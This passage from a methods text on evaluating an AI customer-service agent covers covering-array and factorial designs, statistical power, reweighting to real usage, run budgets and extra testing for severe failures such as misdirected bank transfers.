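Stage one runs each row of the 16-row covering array once on each of 20 tasks, so every pair of settings is tested at least once on every task. Stage two takes three suspect factors with two levels each and runs all eight combinations on 35 tasks, the original 20 and 15 new ones. For each task, the evaluator picks the levels of the other four factors at random and keeps them the same in all eight runs. The estimates then average over many settings of those four factors, and runs on the same task can still be compared in pairs.

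The table shows the smallest effect, in percentage points, that each comparison has an 80% chance of detecting. It uses the components above, assumes that each combination's effects on individual tasks are independent, and allows a 5% risk of a false alarm per comparison.

| Stage | Comparison | Runs on each side | Same tasks | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | two levels of a two-level factor | 160 and 160 | 10 | 14 |
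| One | two languages | 80 and 80 | 14 | 20 |
| One | a pair in two rows with all other rows | 40 and 280 | 15 | 21 |
| One | a pair in one row with all other rows | 20 and 300 | 20 | 29 |
| Two | two levels of a suspect factor | 140 and 140 | 11 | 15 |
| Two | difference of differences | four groups of 70 | 21 | 30 |

Suppose again that the agent succeeds 80% of the time, except on Hindi with a related distractor, where it succeeds 60% of the time. Rows 9 and 10 contain this pair, so their average should be noticeably lower than that of the other rows. Both rows also put the relevant document last, so the factors to test in stage two are language (English or Hindi), distractor (none or related) and document order.

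In stage two, the evaluator can compare Hindi conversations with and without a related distractor, with 70 runs of each and both document orders equally common. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 20-point drop has a 96% chance of being detected. The evidence that the distractor hurts more in Hindi than in English is weaker, because that difference of differences has a standard error of 7.6 points and a 20-point difference has about a 75% chance of being detected. An interaction of all three factors would have to reach about 42 points on the same unhalved scale to have a good chance of being detected, so stage two provides little information about such interactions.

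Stage one can only identify pairs that might cause a drop. Testing all 169 pairs at the 5% level would produce about eight false alarms even if no setting had any effect. The pairs with the worst results also usually scored low partly by chance, which exaggerates their effects. The evaluator should therefore estimate the size of a drop from stage two alone.

Putting all 600 runs into stage one would allow 37 tasks and lower the standard error of the overall average from 0.077 to 0.059. But the effects of the distractor and the document order would still be confounded, however many tasks the company added. The second stage justifies its runs if stage one finds a suspect. If it finds none, the company can instead run another 16-row array, with the levels shuffled, on 17 tasks, which takes 272 runs and covers new triples.

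The plan detects small effects poorly. If a distractor lowers scores by 5 points in every language, both stages will probably miss it. A company that cares about a 5-point drop needs a larger budget or fewer questions.

### From the array's average to the expected score

Half of the rows in stage one contain a related distractor, and real conversations may contain one far less often, so the average over the 320 runs may not match the agent's success rate in real use.

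If the agent succeeds on 86% of conversations without a related distractor and 74% of those with one, the array's average is 80%. If only one real conversation in ten contains a related distractor, the expected success rate is 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 74 = 84.8%. The company would underestimate its agent's success rate by almost 5 percentage points solely because of the rows it chose.

The simplest fix is to weight the rows so that the eight without a related distractor share 90% of the weight and the eight with one share 10%. This reduces precision, since half of the runs now count for little. With weights w that add up to 1, the effective number of rows is 1/Σw², which is 9.8 here instead of 16.

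Weighting rows gets harder as more factors need correcting. Sixteen rows can't match the frequencies of 1,152 combinations, particularly if some settings tend to occur together, such as Hindi and telephone service. A model handles this better:

1. Label a sample of real conversations with their level of every factor, to estimate how common each combination is.
2. Fit a model of the success rate with main effects and any interactions that stage two confirmed.
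3. Predict the success rate for every combination, and average the predictions with the frequencies as weights.

The result depends on the model, which can't account for an interaction that nobody measured. An error matters most when the combination is common. If 40% of customers write in English about a retail order, the company should test that combination often instead of relying on the model's prediction.

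It can also avoid the model by drawing conversations at random, in proportion to how often they occur. At a success rate of 85%, 100 independent conversations give a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. That is a good use of 100 runs for a company that has to publish one number, but a poor way to find rare failures, because a combination that occurs in one out of 500 conversations has an 82% chance of not appearing in the sample.

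### When runs don't all cost the same

Some levels cost more to run than others. Long tool descriptions use more tokens, and Swahili conversations may need a translator to check them. To compare the averages of two levels at the lowest cost, the evaluator should make the number of runs at each level proportional to the standard deviation of its results divided by the square root of its cost per run. If the standard deviations are equal and a Swahili run costs four times as much as an English one, the evaluator should do twice as many runs in English.

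With a budget equal to 500 English runs, an even split gives 100 runs in each language. The optimal split gives 167 in English and 83 in Swahili, which lowers the variance by only 10%. It also leaves half of the English runs without a Swahili run on the same task, and pairing runs by task lowers the variance by far more than that in this suite. Equal numbers are therefore usually better.

Results can vary more at some levels than at others, which also raises the question of how to divide the budget. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed the records of public agent benchmarks and found that an allocation based on each group's variance can change the number of tasks required. It took the variances from the completed records, but an evaluator with a new agent has to estimate them from a pilot or from earlier agents.

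Writing tasks often costs more than running them, and this affects how many runs each task should get. Suppose it costs $40 to write a task and check all its versions, and $1 to run it. Ignoring the condition term, if each task is run m times under different conditions, the variance of the average is proportional to 0.10 + 0.10/m for a given number of tasks, and each task costs 40 + m dollars. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the product of these two expressions is smallest, which happens when m is √40, or about six. If writing a task costs as much as a single run, the best m is one. Expensive tasks therefore justify more runs each, and the evaluator should use those runs to test new conditions before repeating old ones.

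### Extra rows for severe failures

These calculations all treat failures as equally bad. A rude answer and a transfer of money to the wrong account both score zero. If one kind of failure is much worse, the company should test for it more than estimating the average score requires.

The company can raise the strength of the array for the dangerous part of the suite. To cover every triple that includes banking, the banking rows have to contain every pair of levels of the other six factors. This takes at least 12 rows, because language and distractor alone have 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of levels. The array already has four banking rows, so the company needs at least eight more, which adds at least 160 runs if each row is run on 20 tasks. If the company has results from earlier agents, it can use them to decide which rows to run first. When it calculates the expected success rate, it should weight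 the extra rows by the small share of conversations they represent in actual use.

Showing that a severe failure is rare takes far more runs than finding a common one. If a combination passes all of its 20 runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 1% takes 299 independent runs without a failure, so the company would spend half of its budget on a single combination. If sending even one transfer in a hundred to the wrong account is unacceptable, testing at this scale can't show that the agent is reliable enough, and the company should add a safeguard outside the agent, such as asking the customer to confirm the recipient.
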